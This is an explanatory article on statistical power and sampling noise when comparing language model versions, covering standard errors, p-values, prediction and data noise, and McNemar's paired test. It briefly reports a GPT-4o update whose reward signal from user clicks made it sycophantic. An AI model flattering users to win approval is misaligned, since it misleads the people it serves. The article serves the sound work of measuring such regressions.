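# Statistical power and sampling noise in comparing language model versions

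## What does it mean to say that two versions of a model differ?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, usually an answer to a user's request. Companies that run these models change them often, and with each change they compare the old and new versions on a set of test questions. A version is the model together with everything that determines how it answers: its weights (the numbers that training sets), its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), its sampling settings and the software that runs it. Changing any of these can alter how often the model refuses requests, flatters users or breaks its developer's rules.

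Two versions of a model almost never get the same score, even when nothing relevant has changed, because test sets are small and a model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Telling these chance differences from real ones is a statistical problem, similar to the one in medical trials and opinion polls.

### Why developers compare versions

Some changes happen in training, commonly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The company believes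 that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Test results before launch had generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Better statistics would not have helped, because a comparison covers only the behaviours that somebody scores.

Other changes leave the weights alone. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about a coding product to three such changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt line that capped the length of its answers. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the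 problem. The system-prompt line had passed several weeks of testing without a visible regression. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and removed the line.

An outsider cannot judge whether the 3% drop was real, because the post gives neither the number of test items nor an error bar. Two models dropped, which is evidence against chance. But the drop came from one evaluation out of a larger set, and the more evaluations a company runs, the more likely it is that one of them moves by luck.

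Such omissions are common. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that technical reports usually compare a base model with several fine-tuned versions of it or with a leaderboard of competitors. Yet according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, the field has mostly treated the resulting scores as exact measurements. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise criticizes a "highest number is best" mentality and proposes analysing evaluations as experiments.

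### Observed rates and true rates

To compare two versions, a developer sends the same set of test prompts to both. Each version writes its answer by randomly drawing words, or pieces of words, according to probabilities it computes, which is one source of chance in the results. A grader (a person, a program or another language model) then scores each answer 1 if it shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it does not. The average of each version's scores is its observed behaviour rate, and the developer compares the two rates.

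Suppose a developer has 400 test prompts, each designed to get the model to break the same rule. The old version breaks it on 24 prompts, or 6%. The new version breaks it on 36, or 9%. The rate appears to have risen by half, and the developer has to decide whether to delay the release.

But 6% and 9% describe one set of answers to one set of prompts. The developer wants to know the true rate, the figure that unlimited testing would give. Miller treats the test prompts as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of prompts of the same kind. The true rate is then the average score over that population, and the observed rate is an estimate of it.

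A difference between two versions can also mean a difference on the test questions alone. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the fixed set of test questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the example, the developer could measure the difference in benchmark accuracy as precisely as she likes by running each version on the same 400 prompts repeatedly, but she still wouldn't know whether a different 400 would have shown the same gap. Users will send prompts outside the test set, so the difference across the population of prompts is usually what matters for a release, and the calculations below concern that difference.

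The calculations assume that the prompts are a random sample, but developers seldom draw prompts at random. They write them or pick them out of logs. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, note that assumptions of random sampling are easy to write down and hard to satisfy or verify. If the 400 prompts lean towards blunt requests, the results describe a population of mostly blunt requests, and real users may be subtler.

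### How far chance can move a rate

Let *p* be a version's true rate. A single score is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) works out as *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. Taking the square root returns the result to the scale of the rate itself and gives the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value:

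SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The developer does not know *p*, so she uses the observed rate instead. The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) = 0.0119, or 1.19 percentage points, for the old version and 1.43 points for the new one.

With a few hundred prompts, the failure rates from repeated test sets would roughly follow a normal distribution centered on the true rate, with about 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of it. A version with a true failure rate of 6% would therefore fail about 15 to 33 times on most sets of 400 prompts.

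That range assumes the old version's true rate is 6%, but 6% is only an estimate from 24 failures, which is also a noisy count. So although 36 lies outside the range, the comparison has to include the sampling error in both counts. When two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0119² + 0.0143²) = 0.0186, or 1.86 percentage points.

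| | Failures in 400 | Observed rate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 24 | 6.0% | 1.19 points | 3.7% to 8.3% |
| New version | 36 | 9.0% | 1.43 points | 6.2% to 11.8% |
| New minus old | 12 | 3.0 points | 1.86 points | −0.6 to +6.6 points |

This unpaired calculation treats the scores as if each version had answered a separate set of 400 prompts. An outsider can do it from the two published rates and the size of the test sets. Because both versions answered the same prompts, the developer can also do a paired comparison, which usually gives a smaller standard error.

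The last column extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of each estimate. If the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals computed this way over many repeated studies would contain the true value. Any single interval either contains it or does not. The row for the difference is the one to use for comparing the first two estimates, because checking whether their intervals overlap can mislead. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which two intervals overlap but the difference between the estimates has a p-value of 0.03.

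### What the p-value measures

Dividing the observed difference by its standard error gives a z-score of 3.0 / 1.86 = 1.61, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.11. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two versions have the same true rate (the null hypothesis) and every other assumption in the calculation is correct. Under those conditions, about one comparison in nine would show a gap of 3 points or more.

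The p-value of 0.11 is calculated by assuming that nothing changed, so it can't be the probability that nothing changed. Many people nevertheless read it as an 11% chance that nothing changed, and hence an 89% chance that the new version differs. Two imaginary cases show why this is wrong. Suppose an engineer loads the old version twice by mistake and gets 24 failures against 36. Then suppose she had instead deleted the rule from the system prompt and got the same counts. The p-value is 0.11 both times, but in the first case it is certain that nothing changed, and in the second it would be surprising if nothing had. Working out the probability that nothing changed also requires knowing how plausible a change was before the test.

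The American Statistical Association thought the error common enough to issue a formal statement. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, explains that a p-value is a statement about data in relation to a hypothetical explanation, not about the explanation itself. Training does not reliably prevent the error. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret such results in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. In one of those studies, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

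The phrase "every other assumption" matters because, as Greenland and colleagues stress, the p-value tests all the assumptions at once, and you can't tell from a small one which of them failed. A small p-value may arise because the behaviour changed, because the grader became stricter between the two runs, or because the developer checked twenty behaviours and reported the one that appeared to change.

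### False alarms, missed changes and power

A release decision is yes or no, so developers who test for significance usually fix a threshold in advance, most often 0.05, and declare a change when the p-value is at or below it. They can raise a false alarm (a "Type I error") by declaring a change when there is none, or miss a change (a "Type II error") by failing to declare a real one. The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. If it is 0.05 and the other assumptions are correct, about 5% of comparisons between versions with equal true rates will produce a false alarm.

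Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a stated size. Suppose the true rates were 6% and 9%. The test on 400 prompts would declare a change only if the observed gap exceeded about 3.6 points (1.96 × 1.86), which would happen in about 36% of repetitions. The developer would therefore miss a 50% relative increase nearly two times in three. She could have worked this out from the test's design before running any prompts. Greenland and colleagues warn that power is a poor guide to a result already in hand. The confidence interval is better for that purpose.

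Two teams that test the same real change can reach different results even if each has 80% power. Greenland and colleagues calculate that both will detect the change at best 64% of the time. About one time in three, one team will find the change and the other will miss it, though neither has made a mistake.

The 5% threshold and the 80% target are conventions. Arslan and Zenker (2024), in *Cohen’s Convention, the Seriousness of Errors, and the Body of Knowledge*, trace the 5% to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 called it "convenient". The 80% comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called it "arbitrary but reasonable" and offered it for investigators with no other basis for choosing. Together they allow a 5% rate of false alarms and a 20% rate of missed changes, which amounts to treating a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss.

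Cohen had scientific discovery in mind, where a false finding enters the literature and misleads others. The ratio may not suit a developer checking for harm, because a false alarm may only lead to a few days of further testing, while a missed change reaches every user. The developer can base the choice on these consequences instead, and could reasonably accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

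With a threshold, a small difference in the evidence can also change the conclusion. If the new version had failed 38 times instead of 36, the p-value would have been 0.064. One more failure would have lowered it to 0.048, and the result would have counted as a change.

### Whether, how much, and whether it matters

Asking whether two versions differ combines three questions with separate answers. The first is whether there is any difference at all. The p-value bears on this question, and a value of 0.11 means that the data would not be very unusual if the true rates were equal.

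Another question is how large the difference is. The best estimate is a rise of 3 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 6.6. Someone who sees only "not significant" can easily take it to mean "no change", but the data are also reasonably compatible with a rise of 6 points, which would double the rate of rule-breaking. Stating the interval makes the possibility of such a large rise harder to overlook. In work that Lytsy and colleagues review, 39% of students took a non-significant result to show no effect when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

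No formula can determine whether the difference matters. With enough prompts, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Rates of 6.0% and 6.2%, each measured on 400,000 independent prompts, give a z-score of 3.7 and a tiny p-value, yet many developers would still ship the new version. A rise of 3 points means 30 more failures in every thousand conversations of the kind tested. A developer may accept that if each failure is a clumsily formatted answer, but if each one discloses a user's private data, she has good reason to stop the release and run more prompts, even at a p-value of 0.11.

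## Where does the noise in a comparison come from?

The standard error of 1.86 points on the developer's 3-point rise comes from two sources of chance, the selection of the 400 prompts and the variation in the answers each version gives to the same prompt. Repeating the same prompts averages out only the variation in the answers, so she needs to know how much each source contributes before she runs more tests.

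### Splitting the variance

Imagine that only two prompts exist, A and B, and that users send them equally often. A tester picks one at random, sends it to a model once, and scores the answer (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). Three models with very different habits could all break the rule half the time:

| | Failure rate on A | Failure rate on B | Data variance | Prediction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
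| Consistent model | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mixed model | 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Erratic model | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Data variance measures how far the prompts' failure rates lie from the overall rate. For the mixed model, 90% and 10% each lie 0.4 from the average of 0.5, so the data variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Prediction variance measures how unpredictable the answer to a prompt is. For a prompt with failure rate *p*, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for both prompts. These two variances produce variation in a test score, called data noise and prediction noise respectively.

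The two variances always add up to the total, a result known as the law of total variance. Miller writes it as

Var(*s*) = Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]

where *s* is the score of a single answer, *x* is the average score a prompt would get over unlimited answers, *σ*² is the variance of the answers to one prompt, and E is the average over prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes the same law as

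Var<sub>*x,ε*</sub>[*A*] = Var<sub>*x*</sub>[E<sub>*ε*</sub>[*A*]] + E<sub>*x*</sub>[Var<sub>*ε*</sub>[*A*]]

where *A* is the score and *ε* is the random draw behind the answer. Anyone reading both papers should watch the letter *x*, which is a prompt's average score in Miller's and the prompt itself in Wang's. Wang's E<sub>*ε*</sub>[*A*] is Miller's *x*, and his Var<sub>*ε*</sub>[*A*] is Miller's *σ*².

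When scores are 0 or 1, the total variance is always *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the overall failure rate, so we can't separate the variance between prompts from the prediction variance with a single run. Two independent answers to a prompt with failure rate *p* disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half the share of prompts on which two runs disagree estimates the prediction variance.

The old version failed on 24 of 400 prompts, which gives a total variance of 0.0564. Suppose the developer runs it again on the same prompts and gets another 24 failures, but only 13 of them are on prompts that failed the first time. Then 11 prompts failed only in the first run and 11 only in the second, so the runs disagree on 22 prompts, or 5.5%. Half of that, 0.0275, is the prediction variance, and the remaining 0.0289 of the total is data variance. About half of her noise would then come from which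 prompts she happened to use, and the other half from randomness in the model's answers.

### Which part is larger in practice

A comparison of two versions measures the difference between their scores on the same prompt. The law of total variance also splits the variance of this difference into data noise and prediction noise, but in different proportions. If the same prompts are hard for both versions, subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the effect of prompt difficulty, which removes most of the data noise. The prediction variances of the two versions add up, because each version generates its answers independently.

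Wang measured prediction noise and data noise for many pairs of models, using millions of individual scores, and found that prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, he had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise, so the variance was about four times as large. The imbalance was greater for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, their standard error from prediction noise was about six times that from data noise. With one answer per problem, the difference between these runs had a z-score of 1.7. Averaging the scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

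The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on the temperature, a sampling setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

All of these tests score whether an answer is correct, and Wang notes that other kinds of test may behave differently. The data noise cancels in his comparisons because his models mostly found the same problems hard. But a developer who rewrites a rule wants to change the answers to some prompts but not others, so the difference between her versions may vary a lot from prompt to prompt, and that variation is data noise. She can check whether it does by collecting several answers per prompt from both versions.

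### Asking each prompt more than once

If the developer collects *K* answers to each of *n* prompts and averages them prompt by prompt, the variance of the overall rate becomes

( Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²] / *K* ) / *n*

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the prediction variance. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts. The prompts' average scores then have a variance of 1/12, and the average prediction variance is 1/6. With *K* answers per prompt, the total variance is (1 + 2/*K*)/3 of its value with one answer. Two answers cut the total by 1/3, four by 1/2 and six by 5/9. Unlimited answers could cut it by no more than 2/3, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts.

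With the split estimated above, sampling four answers per prompt would lower the standard error of the old version's rate from 1.19 points to 0.95, and sampling more answers per prompt could not lower it below 0.85.

Four answers to the same prompt share that prompt's difficulty, so it is a common mistake to treat those 1,600 answers as 1,600 separate observations. Doing so gives a standard error of 0.59 points, which would be correct for one answer to each of 1,600 different prompts. Because of this shared difficulty, answers to new prompts reduce the noise more than the same number of repeated answers to existing ones. Repeating makes sense when prompts are scarce, for instance because an expert has to write each one.

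### Why a lower temperature does not help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise, though it takes less compute than sampling more answers. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), which in theory eliminates this noise. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The variance of the questions' average scores triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question was already 1/4, so the change doesn't reduce it. It also turns noise that extra answers could reduce into noise that they can't, much as Wang found on CRUXEval.

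A lower temperature can also change the average score or failure rate being measured. In a variant of Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer ranges from 1/3 to 1, lowering the temperature raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. The effect could be large for rare failures. Suppose a model answers each prompt with a single word and, in normal use, picks a forbidden word 6% of the time. At temperature zero it will never pick that word, so the test will show a failure rate of 0% even though the model fails 6% of its users.

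Changing the temperature can also shift scores in real tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2, however, scored about the same at zero as at its usual setting of 0.2. It is therefore better for developers to test at the temperature their users will get. When the answer is a single token, Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns to that token as the score, which removes prediction noise without changing the temperature.

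### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Even greedy decoding doesn't make the answers repeatable, because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model computes many long sums for every token. When its two most probable tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

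A computer that repeats the same sum in the same order gets the same result, so something must change the order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, identifies the main cause as server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the software orders its additions differently for different batch sizes, which depend on how many other people are using the server. The company gave one large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the rewritten software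 took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

The post disputes the popular explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, and quotes a version of it from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The disagreement hardly affects that paper's measurements, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the batch size and the type and number of processors. They ran four models with greedy decoding in twelve such setups. With numbers stored in BF16, a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the setups, which is less than three problems. On MATH500 its standard deviation was about 1 point. Using a 32-bit format almost eliminated the variation but doubled memory use and running time.

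Reasoning models were the most affected, since they write thousands of tokens before answering and often have two nearly tied candidates for the next token. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching between two 16-bit number formats alone changed the outputs of the same model on the same hardware.

Rounding adds little to the noise when a developer tests at an ordinary temperature. When Yuan and colleagues sampled four random answers per problem on MATH500, the BF16 averages varied across setups with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points, roughly what fresh random draws would produce anyway. But rounding does mean that a single run at temperature zero doesn't give a definitive score.

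### Tests of agents

Small divergences can grow when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as a code editor, because each step depends on the ones before. Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of three models, two temperatures and two sets of agent software ten times on the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, for 60,000 runs in all. Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The spread was no smaller at temperature zero, and in some cases it was larger. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested agents on web development at temperature zero and found that more than one task in ten changed between pass and fail on an identical rerun.

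Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be just a lucky run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the spread they found is not universal and that developers should measure their own.

Error bars computed by rerunning one set of tasks are still too narrow, because the tasks never change and the reruns leave out the data noise. One of the combinations, the model Qwen3-32B with software called R2E-Gym, solved 23.9% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the ten runs. The formula √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) gives a total standard error of 1.9 points for a single run. Because variances add, the choice of problems must account for about 1.3 points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that rerunning the test misses nearly half the variance.

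An agent's score also depends on the machines it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the model and the tasks of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark the same and changed only the limits on computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones, partly because strict limits killed programs over brief spikes in memory use. Generous limits also let the agent use otherwise impossible approaches, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to reset the resource limits in version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors.

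The machines used for testing can bias a comparison, although Anthropic's title calls their effect "noise". If the old version ran on small machines in March and the new one on large machines in June, the gap between their scores includes the effect of the machines. Repeating the tests on the same machines will not remove that effect, and the standard error does not account for it. The developer can avoid the problem by running both versions side by side on the same equipment, even if that means testing the old version again. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates seem to change with the time of day, though it has not measured this. Alternating between the two versions during a run would guard against that.

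### Variation between training runs

When a developer retrains a model to change a rule, some of the noise comes from the training itself. Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the training examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce models with different weights, and the true rates at which these models break a rule can differ.

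Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety test results vary with the random seed used in training. They fine-tuned two small models, training them further on a modest set of examples, and repeated each run with five seeds. They sent every fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Randomness in the answers contributed to that gap but probably can't explain all of it. With 440 fixed prompts, this randomness gives each score a standard error of at most 2 points, so on its own it would typically spread five scores over less than 5 points.

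*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of teaching a model when to refuse. The share of harmless requests wrongly refused differed by up to 8.0 points between seeds, and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests by up to 2.3. These are the largest of some 35 gaps for each measure, so a typical gap is smaller. They also include ordinary test noise. Neither study covers reinforcement learning on a large model, where results could vary more or less between seeds.

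Whether seeds matter depends on what the developer wants to know. If she is deciding whether to release the new model, she can ignore variation between seeds, because she would be releasing that exact model, whatever caused it to break the rule more often. But if she wants to know whether the edited rule caused the increase, she has to allow for the chance that retraining with the *old* rule would have produced a similar one. Suppose failure rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each version comes from one training run, so the standard error of the edit's effect is √(1.86² + 1² + 1²) = 2.34 points, and the z-score of her 3-point rise falls from 1.61 to 1.28. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error would not fall below 1.4 points.

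Wang counts training seeds as a source of prediction noise. Averaging out that noise requires more training runs, which are expensive, because more answers from the same two models won't reduce it. Editing the system prompt doesn't change the weights, so it adds no noise from training seeds.

### Hand-picked test sets

The assumption of random sampling is especially doubtful for the suites that developers use to check a product for regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). Anthropic, for example, organized its tests for the coding product Claude Code by problem area, starting with concision and file edits and later adding over-engineering. A developer with such a suite might object that she sampled nothing, so there is no population and no data noise.

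The objection is right if she cares only about the prompts in the suite. Some prompts are requirements in themselves. For example, the model must never again give the answer that caused last month's incident. Wang compares such cases to a driving test whose questions are public. If her claim is only about these prompts, only prediction noise matters, and she can make it as small as she likes by sampling enough answers per prompt.

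In the example, suppose prediction noise also makes up about half of the new version's variance. The standard error from the answers alone is then about 1.3 points, so the 3-point rise is 2.3 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.02. The developer would have fairly good evidence that the new version breaks the rule more often on these 400 prompts, but not yet that it does so on prompts of this kind in general.

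Usually, though, a prompt from last month's incident represents the many ways users might cause the same failure. Data noise then matters, even if the model answers every prompt the same way each time. Wang gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. With a different 100 questions, each score could easily have been 5 higher or lower, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence of which model is better.

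For a hand-picked suite, the population is at best the set of prompts that the same people might have written or collected on another day. The standard error describes how much the result would vary across such suites, but not how far all of them differ from what users send. To measure that difference, the developer needs prompts drawn from real use.

Hand-picking also creates a bias if the developer collects prompts *because* the old version failed on them. Suppose the old version breaks the rule half the time on each of 100 borderline prompts. In one run it will fail on about 50, and if she keeps those 50 as her suite, its recorded failure rate on them is 100%. An identical model would fail on only about 25 of them, so the failure rate would appear to halve even though the model had not changed. Running the old version again on the finished suite corrects this error. But the suite will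 still consist of the old version's weak spots, so a new version with just as many weak spots elsewhere will look like an improvement.

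## Why compare two versions prompt by prompt?

The p-value of 0.11 for the developer's 3-point rise comes from two totals, 24 failures and 36. But she sent the same 400 prompts to both versions, so she also knows which prompts each of them failed on:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 356 | 20 | 376 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 364 | 36 | 400 |

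Both versions fail on the same 16 prompts. If their failures were unrelated, they would share only about 2 (9% of 6% of 400). The unpaired formula treats the scores as independent, so it overstates the noise in the difference.

### The paired standard error

Let *A* be the old version's score on a prompt and *B* the new version's. If the scores lie *a* and *b* away from their averages, their difference lies *b* − *a* away from its own average, and the square of that is *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*. Averaging over prompts gives

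Var(*B* − *A*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is the average of *ab*. It is positive when the versions tend to fail on the same prompts and zero when their failures are unrelated. For scores of 0 and 1, it equals the share of prompts that both versions fail minus the product of their failure rates. Here, that is 0.04 − 0.06 × 0.09 = 0.0346.

The paired variance is therefore 0.0564 + 0.0819 − 2 × 0.0346 = 0.0691, and the standard error is √(0.0691 / 400), or 1.31 points instead of 1.86. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points and no longer includes zero. Pairing halves the variance, a reduction that would take 800 prompts without it.

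An outsider can do the same calculation if the developer publishes the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.51 here. Miller gives the formula

SE<sub>paired</sub> = √( SE<sub>*A*</sub>² + SE<sub>*B*</sub>² − 2 SE<sub>*A*</sub> SE<sub>*B*</sub> Corr(*A*, *B*) )

and asks authors of technical reports to include these correlations along with the paired differences and their standard errors. When the two variances are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

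### When pairing helps

With the same totals of 24 and 36, the overlap could have been anywhere from 0 to 24 prompts. The p-values below come from McNemar's test, which the next part explains.

| Both versions fail | Only the new fails | Only the old fails | Paired standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 0 | 0.85 points | 0.0005 |
| 16 (the example) | 20 | 8 | 1.31 points | 0.036 |
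| 2 | 34 | 22 | 1.86 points | 0.14 |
| 0 | 36 | 24 | 1.93 points | 0.16 |

Comparing two versions prompt by prompt helps when both tend to do badly on the same prompts, as the models Wang compared mostly did. Miller expects this to be common even for unrelated models.

Comparing prompt by prompt stops helping when a change moves the failures to other prompts. A rewritten rule might stop the model from giving in to blunt requests but make it easier to fool with role-play. Pairing also doesn't help if every prompt is equally hard, say with a 6% chance of failure under the old version and 9% under the new. Each version draws its answers independently, so their scores can only be correlated through differences between prompts.

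Even then, the paired calculation is the correct one. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a 2026 audit of a document-classification benchmark, compares prompts on the same documents and describes an unpaired test on such data as invalid and less powerful. In the last row of the table, where no failures overlap, the unpaired standard error of 1.86 points is slightly too small.

Pairing cannot remove prediction noise. If prediction noise again makes up about half of each version's variance, it alone produces a standard error of 1.3 points. That is nearly all of her paired standard error, so pairing has removed almost all the data noise. Sampling four answers per prompt from each version would then lower the standard error to about 0.7 points.

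### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. To apply it, the developer first sets aside the 372 prompts on which the versions agree. These add the same number of failures to both totals, so they don't affect the difference. Of the 28 discordant prompts that remain, the new version alone failed 20 and the old version alone failed 8.

If the true failure rates are equal, a discordant prompt is as likely to go one way as the other. The number that only the new version fails should then behave like the number of heads in 28 tosses of a fair coin, which averages 14 with a standard deviation of √28 / 2 = 2.65. The developer has 20, which is 6 more than expected, so her z-score is 6 / 2.65 = 2.27. The general formula is

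*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

where *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts. McNemar's original statistic is the square of this.

A z-score of 2.27 corresponds to a p-value of 0.023 under a normal approximation, which is rough for 28 tosses. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of each possible number of heads. The probability of 20 or more heads is 0.018, and the probability of 8 or fewer is the same, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.036. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* uses the exact test because several of its discordant counts are small. With fewer than six discordant prompts, the exact two-sided p-value stays above 0.05 even if all of them favor the same version.

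The test works for changes to a prompt as well as for retraining. In one of many exploratory comparisons in *FutureBench* (2026), a change in the instructions raised the rate at which DeepSeek-V3 adopted false answers by 1.9 percentage points. The outcome differed on only 27 of the 902 questions, but 22 changed to the false answer and 5 changed away from it, which gives an exact p-value of 0.002.

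The number of prompts on which the versions agree does not affect the p-value. If the prompts on which they disagree split 20 to 8, the p-value is 0.036 whether the developer tested 400 prompts or 40,000, although the rise would be 3 points with 400 prompts and 0.03 points with 40,000. She should therefore also report the difference and its interval.

### Detecting small losses

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied the exact test to changes that make a model cheaper to run. Many of these changes involve quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Since the researchers wanted to detect only drops in accuracy, they used a one-sided test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give at least as many heads as the number of questions that only the original model got right.

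A one-sided test halves the p-value when the result points in the expected direction, so the developer's p-value would be 0.018. She may use this test only if she decided before seeing the data to test for a rise. Choosing the direction afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 25,282 questions from six public benchmarks. They first made four changes that should not affect quality: a rerun, different serving software, one processor instead of eight, and an older type of processor. Rounding differences still changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores, but about as many questions went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The test did not flag any of the four changes.

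| Change to the model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Scores changed | Accuracy | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Older processors | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.000017 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 points | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

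The KV cache holds intermediate results for the earlier parts of a text so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Storing it in 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. The paired test detected this loss easily, with a standard error of 0.19 points and a z-score of about 4.2. An unpaired calculation from the two accuracies gives a standard error of 0.44 points, which would have reduced the z-score to 1.8.

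The smallest loss that Kübler and colleagues count as detected is 0.29 points, from storing the cache of the larger Llama 3.3 70B in 8 bits. Out of 20,282 questions, 453 changed from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right. They claim in their abstract that the tests can confidently attribute losses of 0.3% to real degradation, but this result is weaker evidence than that suggests. The one-sided p-value is 0.025, so a two-sided test would give about 0.05. They also flag a change if any of three ways of combining the benchmarks gives a p-value below 0.05, which allows more than 5% false alarms, and one of the three gave 0.076 here.

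### Why counting changed scores misleads

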